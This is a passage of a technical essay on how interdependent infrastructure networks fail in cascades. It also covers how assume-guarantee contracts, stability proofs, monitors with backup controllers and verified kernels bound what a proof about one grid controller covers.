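Percolation theory is the mathematics of how a network falls apart as it loses nodes. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, applied it to two networks at once. Network A might be a set of power stations and network B the computers that control them. The researchers paired each node in A with a random node in B. A node works only if it meets two conditions:

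- It belongs to the largest cluster in its own network.
- Its partner in the other network works.

The cascade starts when a randomly chosen share of the nodes in A fails, which also disables their partners in B. These losses break each network into clusters. Every node outside its network's largest cluster then fails, and so does its partner. Because A and B have different links, the nodes cut off in B are mostly not the partners of those already cut off in A. Each round of failures in one network can therefore cause another round in the other.

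The final outcome follows from a short calculation. Suppose that both networks are large and that their links run between random pairs of nodes, with average degree k. Let p be the share of nodes left after the initial removal, and S the share still working at the end. Let f be the chance that a node has no link, within one network, to any node that still works. To survive, a node must escape the initial removal and have at least one link to the survivors in its own network, and its partner must have at least one in the other. Therefore:

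S = p(1 − f)²

A node has kS links to survivors on average, and in a random network the chance of having none is exp(−kS). Substituting for S gives one equation with one unknown:

f = exp(−kp(1 − f)²)

The equation always has the solution f = 1, which means that nothing works. If p is high enough, it also has smaller solutions, and the smallest gives the state in which the cascade stops. Solving it for an average degree of 4, and doing the same for a single network, gives these results:

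| Share of nodes removed at the start | Share still working in a single network | Share still working in each of two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0 |
| 60% | 26% | 0 |

Coupling makes little difference when there are few failures, but the coupled networks collapse when failures reach between 38 and 40 percent. The exact point is the value of p at which the smaller solutions disappear. There, the curve exp(−kp(1 − f)²) just touches the line f, so their slopes are equal and 2kpf(1 − f) = 1. Combining this with the original equation gives f = 0.28467 and p = 2.4554/k.

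For k = 4, the coupled networks collapse when p falls to about 0.614, which means about 39 percent of the nodes have been removed. Just before that point, about 31 percent of the nodes still work, and just after it, none do. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010) explain in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* that a single random network keeps a large cluster until p falls to 1/k. For k = 4, that happens when 75 percent of the nodes are gone, and the largest cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as they are removed. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, calls the coupled collapse a hybrid transition because a gradual decline ends in a jump.

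The collapse takes many rounds. When the initial removal leaves 60 percent of the nodes, the first round of disconnections reduces the working share to 53 percent, and later rounds reduce it to 43, 39 and 36. The decline then slows to one or two percentage points a round before speeding up again, and after about fifteen rounds nothing works. Havlin and colleagues show the same long plateau in simulations with 128,000 nodes. An operator who saw the losses slowing could easily conclude that the emergency was ending.

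Coupling also reverses the effect of hubs, the few nodes with very many links, on a network's tolerance of random failures. A single network with hubs tolerates them well because most failures hit nodes with few links. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node is cut off from the rest of its network. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, among coupled networks with the same average number of links per node, those with more unequally distributed links collapse after fewer random failures.

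All this assumes that every node depends on a partner and fails the instant the partner does, which the buffers at real sites contradict. The thresholds are exact only for infinitely large networks. In a finite network, the point of collapse varies between random trials by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nodes.

### From gradual decline to sudden collapse

Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, dropped the assumption that every node depends on a node in the other network. In their model, the coupling fractions q_A and q_B are the fractions of nodes in A and B that depend on a node in the other network. The remaining nodes are autonomous, meaning they keep working when the other network fails. Havlin and colleagues give the example of a communications server with an emergency power supply.

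After each round of failures, the shares of nodes left in the two networks are:

share left in A = p[1 − q_A(1 − g_B)]

share left in B = 1 − q_B(1 − p·g_A)

Here g_A and g_B are the fractions of the remaining nodes that belong to the largest cluster in each network. Each falls as its network loses nodes. The modeller recalculates them after each round, puts them back into the equations and repeats until the shares stop changing. An autonomous node can still fail if its own network breaks up around it, but losing a partner does not disable it.

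The coupling fractions affect both how many failures the networks can withstand and whether they collapse suddenly or gradually. Parshani and colleagues simulated two networks of 800,000 nodes each, with average degree 2.5. With q_A at 0.7 and q_B at 0.6, the networks collapsed suddenly after losing about 25 percent of the nodes in A. With q_A at 0.2 and q_B at 0.75, they collapsed gradually, at about 40 percent, even though failures still passed back and forth between them. If every node in B depends on A, and both networks have the same, sufficiently high degree, the collapse changes from gradual to sudden as q_A rises past about 0.21.

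There is a simpler formula for networks that depend on each other equally and both suffer random damage at the start. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, calculated the critical coupling fraction for random networks as:

q_c = 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1)/k

For degree 4 the square root is 3, so q_c is 0.5. If more than half of the nodes depend on the other network, the collapse is sudden. At exactly half, the networks break up gradually and disappear once each has lost 50 percent of its nodes. A single network can lose 75 percent, so autonomous nodes reduce the harm from coupling but don't remove it. Some nodes matter more than others, so which ones to make autonomous is a separate question.

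Geography makes coupled networks more prone to sudden collapse. Links in a random network can join any two nodes, but a power line usually joins places close together. Bashan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on square grids, in which each node has links only to its immediate neighbours. They found that q_c fell to zero, meaning that any coupling produced a sudden collapse. A single square grid holds together until it has lost about 41 percent of its nodes, but two fully coupled grids collapse once each has lost about 17 percent.

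The reason is how fast the largest cluster shrinks near the network's breaking point. In a random network, removing one more node cuts off a limited number of others, but in a square grid that number grows without limit as the network approaches its breaking point. Even a small coupling fraction between grids is therefore enough for each round of failures to cause a larger one.

This result applies mainly to long-distance dependencies, such as a water company whose control software runs in a distant data centre. Bashan and colleagues allowed a node's partner to be anywhere in the other network, so a failure in one corner could disable nodes hundreds of kilometres away and start new damage there. The control equipment for a substation normally sits at or near the substation, so damage would tend to return to the area where it began. The result is therefore much weaker evidence that infrastructures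 with local dependencies cannot be separated, even though most infrastructures spread across a map.

The coupling fraction q can also change during an emergency. In the model, a base station with a charged battery counts as autonomous, but only until the battery runs out. Portuguese base stations have two to eight hours of battery, so few would have depended on the grid in the first hour of the Iberian blackout, but most would have by the evening. If the grid had depended on telecoms to a similar degree, the two networks could have moved from gradual decline to sudden collapse partway through the emergency, with no new fault. A model with a single value of q can't show this change because it leaves out buffer time.

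### Load shedding and the benefits of a neighbour

Networks can fail through overload as well as by breaking into clusters. When a line or power station fails, others have to take over its load and may become overloaded themselves. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies this with the sandpile model, which physicists devised in the 1980s to study avalanches.

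Grains of sand, which stand for load, fall on random nodes. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and passes one grain along each link, which may make its neighbours topple too. A small fraction of the moving grains disappears so that the network does not fill up. After a cascade, the toppled nodes remain in place and can take new load, whereas a failed node in the percolation model never returns.

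A node with k links is equally likely to hold any number of grains of sand from 0 to k − 1, so an arriving grain has a 1 in k chance of toppling it. If every node has k links, a toppling node sends out k grains, each with a 1 in k chance of causing another toppling, so each toppling causes one more on average. An average of one is the borderline between cascades that die out quickly and cascades that grow without limit. At that borderline, most cascades are small, but a few cross almost the whole network.

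Brummitt and colleagues asked whether connecting to a neighbour makes those large cascades more or less likely. They took two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them, and compared cascades with no links between the grids, with the existing eight and with sixteen. Adding links reduced the largest cascades within an individual grid. They had no realistic way to add many more, so they explored higher levels of connection on artificial networks with 2,000 nodes each. Each node had three links within its own network and, with some probability, one link to the other.

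The best probability for an individual network was about 0.075, or roughly 150 links between the two. Compared with almost no links, this reduced the chance of a cascade toppling more than half of one network by 70 percent. More links raised the risk again.

The benefit comes from diverting load. At the best level of connection, each toppling causes on average about 0.981 further topplings in its own network and 0.019 in the neighbouring one. The total is still one, so the neighbour doesn't remove load, but the effect of the diversion builds up over a long cascade. If no load came back, the expected number of topplings per step in the original network would fall to about 15 percent of its starting value after 100 steps. Most of the diverted load stays in the neighbour, because most cascades there are small. With too many links, more of it returns, and the neighbour's own cascades spread more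 easily to the original network.

Despite this benefit, adding links in the sandpile model makes the largest cascades across both networks together larger. Each extra link raises the capacity of the nodes at both ends, so the combined network carries more load on average. When Brummitt and colleagues moved existing links instead of adding new ones, this growth in the largest cascades almost disappeared, so the extra load was responsible rather than the connection itself. Small cascades in each network also became more common as the number of links rose.

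The two owners may disagree about how many links to build between their networks. When one artificial network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the best connection probability was about 0.05 for the smaller-capacity network and 0.3 for the larger. A company that chooses connections to protect its own customers can therefore put the other company's customers at greater risk.

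The sandpile result applies most naturally to two networks that carry the same thing, such as two power grids, because a telephone network cannot absorb a grid's surplus electricity. Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that even electricity does not move like sand. The model suggests that cutting off a niche, such as a verified grid, from neighbours run by unverified AI could increase the niche's risk of large blackouts, even if it stopped failures from crossing the border. Spain's lines to France carried power in normal times and disconnected automatically in the emergency, but the sandpile model does not include links that can do this.

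### What power-flow physics changes

Percolation and sandpile models do not follow the physical laws that determine where electricity flows. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters for a single grid. They compared topological measures, which depend only on which nodes are linked, with a simulation of cascading overloads. Their data covered 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, with 29,261 nodes in total.

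One of the topological measures was connectivity loss, the average share of power stations that a node can no longer reach along working lines. It was an unreliable guide to blackout size. The correlation between the two was 0.477 across all the simulations and only 0.21 for random failures, and many disturbances that cut connectivity by less than 10 percent caused very large blackouts.

Topological models could also mislead someone deciding what to defend. An earlier topological study had concluded that attacks on nodes carrying little power could do disproportionate damage. But when Hines and colleagues removed ten such nodes, the average blackout affected 5 percent of demand, compared with 20 percent for ten random nodes and 72 percent for the ten busiest.

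The difference comes from the way current spreads over every available route. In the standard simplified model, known as the DC power-flow approximation, the power flowing from node i to node j is:

F_ij = (θ_i − θ_j)/x_ij

Here θ is the phase angle, how far the alternating voltage at a node runs ahead of a reference point. The line's reactance, x_ij, is its opposition to alternating current. At every node, generation minus demand must equal the total power flowing out along the lines.

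Suppose a power station sends 90 megawatts to a town over two routes, and the second route has twice the reactance of the first. The first carries 60 megawatts and the second carries 30. If the first fails, all 90 megawatts move to the second, which also fails if its limit is 80. The two routes may be far apart, so the next failure can happen a long way from the last. In a 1996 blackout in the western United States, many successive failures were hundreds of miles apart. In a percolation or sandpile model, by contrast, damage within a network spreads only along its links.

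Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, used these equations to test what happens when a grid depends on a communications network. They used a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. Because control networks tend to follow the power lines they serve, they copied the grid's layout for the communications network, then rewired 10 percent of the links at random. The coupling fraction q was the share of grid nodes connected to the communications network. They placed a control centre at the most central point of that network.

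Each simulation began with the failure of randomly chosen nodes and then repeated these steps:

1. If the grid has split into separate parts, balance supply and demand in each part by adjusting generators, cutting off customers or disconnecting power stations.
2. Recalculate the flow on every line.
3. Let the control centre read measurements from the nodes it can reach, and order cuts in demand or generation there to relieve overloaded lines.
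4. Disconnect the most overloaded line that remains.

The process stopped when no line was overloaded or after 30 minutes of simulated time. The control centre chose its orders by minimising the demand it cut plus a heavy penalty for any remaining overload. A run counted as a success if the grid still served at least half of the original demand. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and compared three versions of the connection, with the original percolation model for contrast:

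| Version | What happens when one side fails | Effect of raising q, with 5 percent of nodes failing at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communications keep working through any power failure | Success becomes steadily more likely |
| Intermediate | A communications node fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand cut off | Success becomes steadily more likely, though less than in the ideal version |
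| Vulnerable | As in the intermediate version, and losing a communications node also shuts down the generation and demand at its partner | Success becomes less likely |
| Percolation | Loss of connection in either network breaks the matching links in the other | Success becomes less likely |

Connecting every node worked best in the ideal and intermediate versions, while connecting none worked best in the vulnerable and percolation versions. Korkali and colleagues found no best level between these extremes like the one the sandpile model produces. They also tested four other network layouts with every node connected, and in all four, coupling helped in the intermediate version and did harm under percolation.

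The topological models did rank the layouts from most to least fragile in much the same order as the other models, with square grids at the fragile end and networks with hubs at the robust end. This ranking seems to contradict the finding by Buldyrev and colleagues that hubs become a weakness in coupled networks. The results probably differ because Buldyrev and colleagues paired nodes at random, whereas in the Polish study the communications network was a near copy of the power grid, so most hubs were paired with other hubs.

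The simulation also has serious limits. Its DC approximation holds the voltage at every node at its normal level and ignores reactive power. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) concede in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, an earlier version of the study, that ignoring reactive power is not a particularly good assumption. The Iberian blackout could not happen in such a model, because rising voltage drove it. In the simulation, the control centre's main remedy is to cut demand, which failed to stop the collapse in Spain and Portugal.

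The control centre is also unrealistically good. It finds the best response every minute, and no one sends it false measurements or takes it over. Real connections can carry harmful orders as well as helpful ones. Each simulation covers at most 30 minutes, so it leaves out restoration, which is when telecoms failures appear to have done their harm in Italy and may have done so in Iberia.

### Two assumptions that decide the answer

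These models seem to disagree about whether coupling is dangerous mostly because they describe different kinds of coupling. They make different assumptions about whether a node survives the loss of its partner and whether the connection does anything useful while it works.

In the percolation model, a node fails when its partner fails and the connection has no benefit, so the rules guarantee that adding connections can only do harm. The mathematical contribution is the size of the harm and the discovery that it can arrive suddenly. In the sandpile model, nodes survive and can send excess load across the connection, so some coupling helps. In the ideal and intermediate versions of the Polish study, a grid node that loses communications keeps running without remote control, and communications help to stop cascades while the connection lasts.

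The vulnerable version is especially informative because it changes only what happens when the connection breaks. The control centre can still relieve overloads, but coupling becomes harmful in this simulation because the extra shutdowns outweigh the benefit of control. The size of the harm depends on whether it is measured by the chance of serving at least half of demand or by the average share of demand served. On the second measure, the 2014 version of the study showed only a slight loss.

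Anyone assessing a niche can therefore ask these two questions of each connection, and the answers will vary even within one infrastructure. Grid control resembles the intermediate version, because control networks usually have batteries and power stations can run for a while without contact. A gas-fired power station with no fuel on site and a shop that takes only cards are both closer to the vulnerable version.

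The answer can also change when an operator installs new software. Suppose a power company moves control of its stations to a cloud service, which may coordinate them better than local controllers did. If each station can fall back on a simple local controller, the company has built something like the intermediate version. If the stations shut down when they lose contact, it has built the vulnerable version, and every station it adds increases the harm that one communications failure can do. A proof that the cloud controller always issues safe orders would hold in both cases.

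### Overload models and the value of spare capacity

In the percolation models, sudden collapse results from strong dependence between networks. More recently, İrsoy and Yağan (2025), in *Analysis and Optimization of Robustness in Multiplex Flow Networks Against Cascading Failures*, produced it with overload alone. They consider percolation models suitable for communications networks, where connectivity matters most, but prefer flow models for power, transport, supply chains and finance.

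In their model, each node carries several kinds of load, as a cloud server might handle both computation and storage. When a node fails, the surviving nodes share its load equally, with each kind of load staying in its own layer of the network. A node that becomes overloaded in one layer fails in all of them. In the more general version, each kind of load also uses up some of the capacity available for the other. With two layers, A and B, a node survives only if:

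L_A + β_B·L_B ≤ C_A and L_B + β_A·L_A ≤ C_B

L is the load and C is the capacity in each layer. The β terms measure how much one load interferes with the other. If both β terms are zero, the layers have separate capacities, but an overload in either layer still disables the whole node.

İrsoy and Yağan show that the system's final breakdown is sudden and happens at a critical number of initial failures. They also find that a fixed amount of spare capacity is best divided between the layers in proportion to the average load in each, counting the interference from the other layer, and then equally among the nodes within each layer. With this allocation, the initial failures cause no others up to the critical point. It does better than the common practice of giving each node a margin in proportion to its own load.

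For separate capacities, the critical point follows from simple arithmetic. If a share r of the nodes fails, each survivor receives extra load equal to r/(1 − r) times the average. The survivors cope as long as this doesn't exceed their spare capacity. The largest share of nodes that the system can lose is therefore:

r = spare capacity/(average load + spare capacity)

With spare capacity equal to a quarter of the average load, the system can lose 20 percent of its nodes without further failures. If it loses 21 percent, every remaining node becomes overloaded at once. With spare capacity of an eighth, the limit is about 11 percent.

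These figures are illustrations, because equal sharing ignores the routes that electricity or traffic must take. Hines and colleagues raised the same objection to topological models. But the trade-off directly affects the economic case for verified grid control. If better control leads an operator to halve its spare capacity from a quarter to an eighth, the grid can survive the loss of only about half as many nodes. The controller would have to make up for that by preventing initial failures or by directing load away from overloaded nodes better than equal sharing does.

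## What a proof about one controller covers

A proof about a grid controller depends on assumptions about the telephone lines, customers and power stations around it. Engineers can write these assumptions into a contract, which states what is assumed about a component's surroundings and what the component guarantees if those assumptions hold. The contract determines which outside failures the proof covers and whether the proof can be combined with proofs about neighbouring systems.

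### What a contract promises

Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, define contracts using sets of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete history of everything in the model, such as the frequency, demand and telephone traffic on a grid over a day. A component is the set of behaviours it allows. A contract C = (A, G) consists of the set A of behaviours that meet the assumptions and the set G of behaviours that meet the guarantee. A component M fulfils the contract if:

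M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, every behaviour allowed by M that meets the assumptions also meets the guarantee. The contract places no restriction on behaviours outside A. A controller can therefore fulfil its contract during a blackout if one of its assumptions is false at the time.

Contracts make it easier to replace parts, because a new component can take the place of an old one without a new proof about the whole system, as long as it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Incer and colleagues also give a formula that uses the contract for a whole system and the contract for one existing component to calculate exactly what the rest of the system must do. In principle, a grid operator could use it to work out what to demand of a telephone company.

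### A grid controller with numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A grid carries 30 gigawatts (GW) at 50 hertz. Its inertia constant is 4 seconds, which means that the energy stored in its rotating machines could supply the full 30 GW for 4 seconds. If supply and demand suddenly differ by ΔP gigawatts, the machines absorb or release the difference, and the frequency initially changes at:

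ΔP × 50/(2 × 4 × 30) Hz per second

The 2 appears because stored energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a 1 percent change in speed changes the energy by about 2 percent.

Suppose engineers have proved that a controller keeps the frequency within 0.5 Hz of normal, assuming that no sudden imbalance exceeds 1.8 GW and that full compensation arrives after one second. An imbalance of 1.8 GW moves the frequency by about 0.38 Hz in that second, which is within the limit.

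Now suppose that 4.5 GW of load disconnects at once. Groups of data centres have disconnected together on real grids, though the 4.5 GW figure is invented. The frequency rises by about 0.94 Hz before compensation arrives. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies. The rise stops at 0.94 Hz only if the operator has arranged 4.5 GW of compensation. If the operator has arranged only 1.8 GW, the remaining 2.7 GW keeps pushing the frequency up by about 0.56 Hz per second.

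The formula also contains an assumption about inertia, which falls when solar and wind farms replace large rotating generators. Changing one condition at a time gives these results:

| Sudden imbalance | Inertia constant | Compensation arrives after | Change in frequency | Do the proof's assumptions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 GW | 4 s | 1 s | 0.38 Hz | Yes |
| 2.2 GW | 4 s | 1 s | 0.46 Hz | No, but the frequency stays within the limit |
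| 4.5 GW | 4 s | 1 s | 0.94 Hz | No |
| 1.8 GW | 4 s | 2 s | 0.75 Hz | No |
| 1.8 GW | 2.5 s | 1 s | 0.60 Hz | No |

In the 2.2 GW case, the guarantee no longer holds, but the grid does not fail. The engineers chose a stricter assumption than they needed, since on these figures the grid can tolerate up to 2.4 GW. In the case with a two-second delay, which a slow telephone network could cause, the frequency goes well past the limit even though the imbalance and the controller are unchanged.

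Grid operators usually base a figure like 1.8 GW on the largest single generator or connection they could lose. This method works poorly when many customers respond to the same event, because no single customer is large enough to attract attention.

### Combining two contracts

If two components have contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), Incer and colleagues give their combined contract as:

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

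G = G₁ ∩ G₂

The symbol ¬ means every behaviour outside the set, and each guarantee set includes the behaviours in which that component's assumptions fail. The combined system guarantees everything its two components guarantee. It can assume less of the outside world than the components do separately, because each may provide something the other assumes. The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) covers behaviours that cannot occur while both components fulfil their contracts, so nothing outside the system has to prevent them.

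Combining guarantees works well when dependence runs one way. Suppose a telephone network delivers messages on time if the grid frequency stays within 0.5 Hz of normal. The grid controller guarantees that the frequency stays in that range, so both guarantees hold whenever the grid controller's assumptions do.

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) applies this kind of rule to a standard method for completing a transaction across several databases. A coordinator asks each database whether it is prepared. If all are, it tells them to commit the transaction; otherwise, it tells them to abort. The databases guarantee that no two of them disagree about the outcome, assuming that the coordinator waits for all of them and never orders both a commit and an abort. The coordinator guarantees both conditions, so the whole system is consistent.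 The paper's introductory version also assumes a perfect network, which a real payment system does not have.

Interdependencies are harder. If the grid's compensation commands travel over the telephone network, the grid controller assumes that messages arrive on time, and the telephone network assumes that the frequency is normal. With imbalances below 1.8 GW, there are four possibilities:

| Grid frequency | Telephone messages | Grid controller's contract | Telephone network's contract |
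|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | On time | Kept | Kept |
| Within the limit | Late | Kept | Broken |
| Outside the limit | On time | Broken | Kept |
| Outside the limit | Late | Kept | Kept |

When both systems fail, neither contract is violated, because each contract assumes that the other system works. Both proofs can therefore be correct and the systems can still fail together. The combined contract assumes that this joint failure does not happen, so someone has to rule it out in another way.

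### Why a loop needs a delay

A joint failure of this kind does not always need an outside cause. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024) give an example in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*. A quantity x starts at zero and changes at a rate equal to the cube root of its input. (Their version also allows sudden jumps, which are left out here.) If the input stays at zero, so does x, and the contract "if the input is zero, the output is zero" is true.

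Now connect the output to the input. The equation becomes dx/dt = ∛x, which has more than one solution. One is x = 0 for ever. Another is:

x = (2t/3)^(3/2)

In this solution, x leaves zero without any external disturbance and reaches about 0.54 at t = 1. The contract holds throughout, because the input leaves zero at the same instant as the output. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) also warns that local contracts may not imply safety for the whole system, because the reasoning can be circular. The cube-root example depends on an infinite slope at zero, which is unusual in models of real equipment. It shows a gap in the logic but is not evidence that grids collapse spontaneously.

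Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud close the gap with a stronger condition. The output must start within its guarantee, and whenever the input has met the assumptions up to some moment, the output must keep its guarantee for a little longer, or through the next jump. The loop is safe if the guaranteed outputs are also acceptable as inputs and the set of guaranteed outputs includes its boundary. The proof is by contradiction. If there were a last moment at which the output met its guarantee, the input, which is the same signal, would have met the assumptions up to that moment. The output would then have to keep its guarantee for longer, so that moment could not be the last.

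The battery at a telephone exchange can provide this delay. Together, Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud's results show that one component with such a delay is enough to make a loop of two safe, even if the other has none.

The theorem rules out only a collapse that begins inside the loop. An imbalance of 4.5 GW breaks a different assumption, and the exchange will still fail if the resulting blackout outlasts its battery. The theorem also does not show that the two systems can restart each other after a blackout, because neither starts within its guarantee. For this reason, some power stations can start without outside power, though several failed to do so in Iberia.

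*Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) calls designing contracts much harder than using a given set, especially when the reasoning is circular. For example, if the grid company asks for faster messages, the telephone company may need a steadier power supply to provide them, which changes what the grid company must guarantee.

### When stability proofs run out of slack

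Two controllers can each be stable alone and unstable together, because each reacts to the other's corrections. A system is stable if it returns to its normal state after a disturbance. Engineers often prove this with a Lyapunov function, φ, which works like a measure of excess energy: it is zero in the normal state and positive everywhere else. In simplified notation, the proof has to show that:

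rate of change of φ ≤ α − κ(φ)

Here α measures the outside disturbance, and κ(φ) measures how strongly the system pulls itself back toward normal. This pull grows with φ, so once the system is far enough from normal, the pull exceeds the disturbance and φ falls.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, work out when such proofs can be combined. Their rule requires certificates for the components and another for the connections, showing that the components' guarantees, together with the whole system's assumptions about the outside world, imply every component's assumptions. Components may be connected in loops. In the basic version of the framework, an output depends only on the present state and an input affects only the next state, so there is always a one-step delay between input and output.

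For stability, the certificate also includes an allowance, called slack, for how much the connections between systems weaken the pull back toward the stable state. Slacks add together when systems are combined, so the combined proof works only if enough of the pull remains to return the system to that state.

Suppose the pull equals φ and a first connection uses up 0.4φ of it. The rate of change of φ is then at most α − 0.6φ, so under a steady disturbance φ settles at no more than about 1.7α. A second connection that uses up 0.5φ leaves a pull of only 0.1φ and raises the limit to 10α. A third that uses up 0.2φ would bring the total above φ, and φ would no longer have a guaranteed limit.

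Each component's proof would still be correct, and the combined system might be stable, but someone would have to show that stability by another method. A new neighbour can therefore invalidate the combined proof even if nobody changes the verified controller. Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA funded, show that proofs about components can be combined into a proof of global safety when the connections pass these checks. They leave practical software tools for future work.

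### Avoiding harm and continuing to deliver

Whether a proof still holds when a neighbouring system fails also depends on what it guarantees. A guarantee that a system will not cause harm is easier to preserve than a guarantee that it will keep delivering its service. For example, a laboratory controller might guarantee that the dampers in the air ducts close whenever the power fails. If springs close the dampers, this guarantee doesn't depend on electricity. A guarantee that the laboratory's freezers stay cold does depend on it once the buffer time is over.

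The transaction method that Dardik and Kang studied has the same property. If the network fails halfway through, a database that has reported that it is prepared may have to wait for the coordinator's decision. The payment does not go through, but no two databases record conflicting outcomes. The consistency guarantee requires only that, so it would hold even if the system never completed another payment.

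Dalrymple's sample specification from 2024 is a guarantee only against causing harm, because it covers just the people who would have been unharmed had the controller done nothing. A controller could satisfy it by doing nothing while people lose power in a blackout that a neighbouring system caused.

Some systems have no harmless way to stop. A railway signal can safely turn red, and a cash machine can safely refuse to pay out, but a power grid that disconnects its customers to protect its equipment may cut off water pumps and home medical devices. Stopping an emergency telephone service can also cause harm. To prevent such harm, a guarantee has to cover delivery of the service, so it needs assumptions about fuel, communications and staff. The first condition for a bounded niche, that outside failures do not disable it, also concerns delivery, so a proof that a controller never issues a dangerous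 command cannot establish it.

### Monitors and backup controllers

When an assumption fails, a simpler controller can take over. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed in the 1990s, a main controller runs the system in normal conditions while a monitor checks its actions. If the monitor detects danger, it hands control to the simpler backup. The main controller can be complicated and unverified, perhaps even a general-purpose AI, because the safety proof depends on the monitor and the backup.

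The monitor has to act before the system breaks its limits. Engineers therefore calculate the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. Before the main controller takes each action, the monitor confirms that the system will still be in this set at the next check. If it might not be, the backup takes over immediately.

In the grid example, the frequency rise reaches the 0.5 Hz limit about 0.53 seconds after 4.5 GW of load disconnects. If devices at the power stations measure the frequency and disconnect 4.5 GW of generation within 0.3 seconds, the frequency rises by only about 0.28 Hz. If they rely on a backup in a distant control centre, and waiting for its reply adds half a second, the frequency rises by 0.75 Hz, which exceeds the limit even if the backup's software is flawless.

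The backup has its own contract. If switching is timely, the arrangement works when either controller's assumptions hold. If both assume a working telephone network, the backup doesn't protect against a network failure. Heathrow's electricity supply had this weakness, since the standby transformer drew on the same circuit as one of the transformers it was meant to replace.

The monitor can have the same problem if its measurements arrive over the failed connection. It should therefore switch to the backup when measurements stop arriving, and the backup should use local measurements and its own battery. When the battery runs out, the system needs a final state that requires no supply at all, such as a valve that a spring holds shut. If the final state of a power grid is a blackout, this design can protect the equipment but cannot keep supplying electricity.

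A backup can also do harm in an emergency its designers did not expect. In the Iberian blackout, for example, a backup designed for a shortage of generation did harm by automatically disconnecting customers.

Operators can check some assumptions before an emergency. They could add up the load of all the data centres that might disconnect together and, when the total passes 1.8 GW, arrange more compensation or ask some of the centres to use less power. This is much easier than responding within half a second, but only if the data centres share the necessary information.

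### What verified software withstood

The best practical evidence for strict boundaries comes from HACMS, a program that DARPA, the American military research agency, began in 2012. Researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. They verified some of the most important parts and wrote others in programming languages that exclude common errors. Professional testers then had six weeks and access to the source code, but failed to take control.

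One test on the helicopter's computer resembled a niche beside an untrusted system. The testers started with full control of a section that ran Linux, an ordinary unverified operating system. They could disrupt that section but could not break out of it into the systems that flew the helicopter. Verified software enforced the separation, so the defenders did not need to trust the Linux section.

The separation came from seL4, an operating-system kernel that controls access to memory and other resources. Its developers proved in 2009 that its code matched its specification, and later that a correctly configured seL4 system prevents one program from changing or reading another's data without permission.

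These proofs also assume that the processor works as documented, that a small amount of code for starting the machine and controlling the hardware is correct, and that devices that can write directly to memory are restricted separately. The proofs about reading data do not cover timing leaks, in which one program learns secrets by measuring how long operations take. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of processor flaws that let programs infer protected data in this way. The seL4 proofs remained valid but did not protect against these attacks.

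HACMS shows that a boundary can hold against a hostile neighbour when the designers control every route across it. On the helicopter's computer, all communication between sections had to pass through the kernel. A power grid has no equivalent of that kernel. The data centres in the frequency example could disturb the grid controller through the electricity they share, even if they sent it no messages.

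### Leveson: safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and that examining the parts separately cannot establish it. An accident can happen even when every component does what its designers specified, if the specifications do not fit together.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that sensors on its legs had probably produced a brief signal as the legs unfolded. The software registered this as touchdown and later shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals. The written requirements allowed the software's response, so a proof that the software met them would not have saved the mission.

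Leveson treats safety as a control problem and counts people and organisations as controllers too. In her method, engineers ask whether each command could be dangerous if it is given, withheld, given at the wrong time or applied for the wrong length of time. Engineers who asked this about a grid controller's command to disconnect a district could find that it would also cut power to water pumps, which a specification about voltage omits.

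Advocates of contracts accept much of her diagnosis. Incer and colleagues cite an observation that accidents increasingly arise from interactions between components and a claim that almost all system integration failures occur at interfaces. They present contracts as a way to make integration easier. If the lander's engineers had written a sensor contract that included the false signals and a software contract that assumed there were none, a routine check would have found the conflict.

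This reply works only for facts that somebody has written down. Leveson's method is mainly a way of finding unrecorded facts, so the two approaches are more useful together than either is alone. Her objection still largely holds where people are part of the loop. For example, a contract that required only a prompt telephone call would not have prevented the misjudgement that preceded the Italian blackout of 2003.

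### Dickson: proofs about the physical world

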